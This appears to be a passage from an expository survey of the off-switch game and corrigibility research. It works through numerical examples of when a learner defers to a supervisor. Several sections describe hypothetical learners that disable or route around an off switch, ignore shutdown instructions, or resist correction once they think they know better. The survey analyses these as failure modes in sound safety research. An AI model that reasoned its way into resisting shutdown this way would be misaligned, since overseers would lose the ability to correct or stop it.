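The theorems support the guarantee least. An optimal pair of policies includes a shared code for what the supervisor's actions mean, but players who plan separately can settle on different codes, as in the example of the two rooms. The one-round result of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoids this problem only if the supervisor reasons as the learner expects.

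A designer can supply a means by adding a button with a fixed meaning, and the most studied example is an off switch.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a learner with a plan worth $U$ to the supervisor, who knows $U$ although the learner doesn't. The learner can carry out the plan at once, bypassing its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the supervisor to either allow the plan or switch the learner off.

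Suppose the learner in the rewired building plans to press W at every step, and that button E stays pressed whenever the learner is off. The plan is worth 2.77 more to the supervisor than having the learner off under reward B, and 2.77 less under reward A. If the learner gives B a probability of 0.6, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 2.77 − 0.4 × 2.77 = 0.55 on average. Waiting for her to allow or stop the plan is worth 0.6 × 2.77 = 1.66 on average if she makes no mistakes, because she stops it only under A.

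In general, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = \min\bigl\{P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0],\; P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\bigr\}$$

which is 1.11 here. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the learner considers both a good and a bad outcome possible. This holds even for a learner that is 99% sure of its plan.

The off switch produces this result because her decision whether to use it depends on $U$. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, since the learner with only the old record was also uncertain and acted on the mean. If she let the plan go ahead half the time regardless of $U$, waiting would be worth 0.28, and the learner would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch that someone presses at random to a lightning strike.

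They then allow for a supervisor who makes mistakes as the softmax predicts. She lets the plan go ahead with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a higher $\beta$ makes her decisions more random. When $|U| = 2.77$, she makes the wrong decision 6% of the time if $\beta$ is 1 and 20% if $\beta$ is 2.

| Learner's probability for B | Act at once | Wait, she never errs | Wait, she errs 6% of the time | Wait, she errs 20% of the time |
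|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.66 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| 0.90 | 2.22 | 2.50 | 2.33 | 1.94 |
| 0.99 | 2.72 | 2.74 | 2.58 | 2.19 |

Since the same amount is at stake under both rewards, the learner should wait only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. If the learner's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets the plan go ahead, the corresponding formula is

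$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{she overrides the learner's best guess})$$

The first term grows with the learner's uncertainty and with how closely the supervisor's decision follows the plan's value. The second term is the loss her interventions would cause if they were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool. The car can determine what it should do and the toddler can't, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

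A designer could make the learner wait more often by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations, however, the learner earns the most reward when its uncertainty is accurate. For the same incentive to wait, the loss from excess uncertainty grows with the number of actions the learner can choose from.

### When the supervisor's answer is wrong

The learner's estimate of how often she errs is therefore as important as its estimate of her reward. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which even a small error rate makes asking worse than acting. An assistant thinks an expensive hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of answers are wrong, because of a bad connection,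 a lie or self-deception, the assistant does better to book without asking. An assistant less confident that the hotel is worth booking, with a range from −40 to 60, would keep asking until about 31% of answers were wrong.

Neth also separates listening from deferring. If 2% of answers are wrong, asking the first user and obeying the answer is worth 39.7. If the assistant asks and then decides for itself, the value is 40, because it would book regardless of the answer. The loss therefore comes from obeying the answer rather than from hearing it.

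One reply is that a learner that is right more often than its supervisor should not always obey her. Neth accepts this for a learner with a reasonable prior. But the off-switch proposal was meant to spare designers from writing down the correct reward function, and a correct prior is presumably just as hard to write down.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) defend a more limited version of the original idea. They model the supervisor's choices as messages from which the learner estimates her reward function. The learner always defers to a rational supervisor, but it defers to one with limited reasoning only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference when the supervisor's reasoning is limited, which is compatible with Neth's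 point that it is not sufficient.

Even a supervisor who never errs may lack information that the learner has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that deletes files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

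| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to answer without knowing which code it has. She does best to refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2, for an average payoff of 1. Under the best pair of policies, the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, for an average of 1.75. If it could tell her which code it had, it could always ask, and the average would rise to 2. But more information can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which informing the user better, or allowing limited communication between the two, makes the optimal assistant defer less.

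The learner also has to get its model of her mistakes from somewhere. Suppose she errs 6% of the time but the learner believes she errs 20% of the time. If it gives B a probability of 0.9, it then acts without asking and loses 0.11 on average. It can't safely infer this model from her behaviour alone, since no amount of behaviour identifies both a reward and a planner. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore describes the premise that her intervention is an informative signal as an engineering commitment, which the designer has to build in.

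The learner also assumes that the supervisor has a reward function at all. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which reward function she has is different from being unsure whether she has one, and argues that if some of her values can't be compared, the function the learner is estimating doesn't exist. Benavoli and colleagues prove a related result. Someone who has to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently each time, which looks like error to the learner. They propose letting the learner represent incomplete preferences, so that it doesn't treat these varying choices as evidence of poor judgement.

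### When the learner's reward function contains an error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers mistakes made by the programmers. In one example, a learner has to choose between a safe action worth 1 to the supervisor and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the supervisor knows which. With probability 0.1, a sign error in the program makes the learner believe that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

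The faulty learner takes the risky action whatever she recommends, since even the lower of its two values for that action is greater than 1. The average result is −1.05 even if everything else goes perfectly. Adding an off switch after the risky choice doesn't help, because the learner gets nothing for shutting down and expects at least 2 for continuing, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that the learner's beliefs about the reward are correct.

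Suppose instead that the programmers hard-code the learner to obey a shutdown instruction. The supervisor can then tell it to take the safe action, and shut it down if it takes the risky one. She gets 1 with a working learner and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty learner can reach the risky action's result by a route where she can't intervene, it takes that route.

Carey tries two fixes. The first is a large reward for shutting down, which makes even a working learner shut itself down. The second is a shutdown reward exactly equal to the reward the learner would have expected from continuing. This removes its reason to resist, but the learner still avoids the switch if doing so brings even a tiny benefit, such as spare parts.

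Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard against faulty models. The learner follows the supervisor's instructions for a while, checks whether its model predicts them, and obeys her permanently if it doesn't. Carey's counterexample is a learner that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It sees her repeat what looks like a single action, predicts her perfectly, passes the check, and then performs the bad action. A learner in the old building that had left out reward B would also pass the check, since reward A predicts every press equally well.

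The usual reply is to use a wider prior. Suppose the learner gives B a starting probability of one in a million, then watches the supervisor in the rewired building. There she presses W four times as often under B as under A, and E a quarter as often, so each press of W multiplies the odds of B by 4 and each press of E divides them by 4. The odds are about even once she has pressed W ten more times than E, which takes around 17 presses if B is true. A starting probability of zero would stay at zero whatever she pressed. A wide prior therefore protects against omissions, provided the evidence distinguishes the rewards.

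Carey doubts that anyone can make a prior wide enough, because reasoning about every possible world and every possible reward is intractable, and any shortcuts would also need to be free of errors. He recommends a small, separately verified module that shuts the learner down even if the rest of the program is wrong, and some incentive for the learner to keep that module. He thinks such a system could be described within the cooperative framework.

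### When the learner expects to learn nothing more

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an objection that doesn't require a programming error. Suppose a learner has two candidate reward functions left, each with a probability of one half. It can pursue one alone, achieving 10 under that one and 0 under the other, or compromise and achieve 5 under both. Either way, its expected reward is 5. People left to themselves would achieve 6 under the true reward function. If these are the only options, the learner should let them shut it down.

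But the learner may also be able to avoid shutdown, find out which reward function is true, and achieve 10. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted that, although the switch is the only source of information in their game, a learner with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

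This is harmless if the learner ends up with the right reward function, because its 10 is then also better for the supervisor than her own 6. The danger is that the evidence leads it to a wrong one. By then it can predict whether she will reach for the switch, so seeing her do so gives it no new information. If it expects her to stop a plan it considers good, it attributes this to error and has a reason to prevent her. More evidence therefore usually improves the learner's estimate, but it also weakens the learner's reason to accept correction if that estimate is wrong.

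Designers can't avoid this problem by making the supervisor's behaviour uninformative, because the learner would then have no reason to believe that shutting down leads to anything better. Arbital adds that a learner averages over any uncertainty it can't resolve and then behaves as if its reward function were fixed, much like the learner that gave B a probability of 0.51.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange on this between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that a learner could become certain of a terrible reward function only if its prior had given zero probability to everything better. He added that continuing to observe can also do harm, as when the learner is blocking a railway line, so an uncertain learner would ask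 permission for that too. And if the prior left out the true reward function but included one that secured 99.9% of the achievable benefit, he argued, people would probably still do far better than without help.

Yudkowsky answered that a learner stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can currently state to end up far from what they value. In his view, even a perfect rule would produce a system that needs no correction, which is different from one that accepts correction. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two sides disagree about whether the learner could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

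The example of the two rooms shows that this can happen even when the prior includes the truth. Reward B can start with a probability of 49%, and a learner that sees only the old building will still act against it. But the learner can still be corrected if the supervisor has a switch and rarely errs. It then gains by asking her, and it learns from her answer what it couldn't learn from the record. A switch would help even where her ordinary behaviour reveals nothing, as with the heating, because she could veto a temperature she dislikes. Russell's argument is strongest while the learner still expects her answer to be informative, and Yudkowsky's applies once the learner believes it knows better than she does.

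### Cautious rules in place of the mean

The learner could also minimise the largest possible regret instead of maximising the mean reward. Without a switch, a learner that considers only A and B in the rewired rooms would toss a coin once and keep pressing the chosen button. This earns 1.39 on average under either reward, which is 0.03 less than maximising the mean would earn when B has a probability of 0.51, and 1.11 less when B has a probability of 0.9.

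The coin toss does not depend on how likely the rewards are, but the designer still has to choose which rewards to include. If $x$, the payoff of each step in the east room, can lie anywhere between −2.77 and 5.55, a fair coin remains the best choice. If the upper limit is raised to 11.09, the learner should choose W with probability 0.7, however improbable the added values are.

With an off switch, the same rule makes the learner defer more to the supervisor. If she errs 6% of the time, acting at once and switching itself off can each lead to a regret of 2.77, while waiting for her decision limits regret to 0.16. The learner therefore waits even if it gives B a probability of 0.99, although acting would then have the higher expected reward. If the 0.99 is accurate, waiting reduces the average reward by 0.14.

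Other cautious rules can do the opposite. A learner that maximises its worst-case average would switch itself off without asking, because being off guarantees 0 and waiting averages −0.16 if she has reward A. Neth warns that rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that use imprecise probabilities, can lead a learner to refuse free information because it might be misleading. No such rule would stop Carey's faulty learner, because the risky action looks best under both of the values it considers.

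The remaining option is to take shutdown out of the calculation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a reason to do so. It considers a class of environments in which an agent can, among other things, shut itself down or permanently replace its rewards with a larger constant. No single reward function, maximised in the usual way, can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction across the class. This doesn't show that every such agent will resist correction in a given environment.

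Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the supervisor's shutdown instruction lexical priority, meaning that no amount of task reward can outweigh it. The learner compares two plans by task reward only if both respect the instruction equally well. Benavoli and colleagues show that this meets the requirements in theory, but acknowledge that a learner would have difficulty learning such a preference from data about people's choices.
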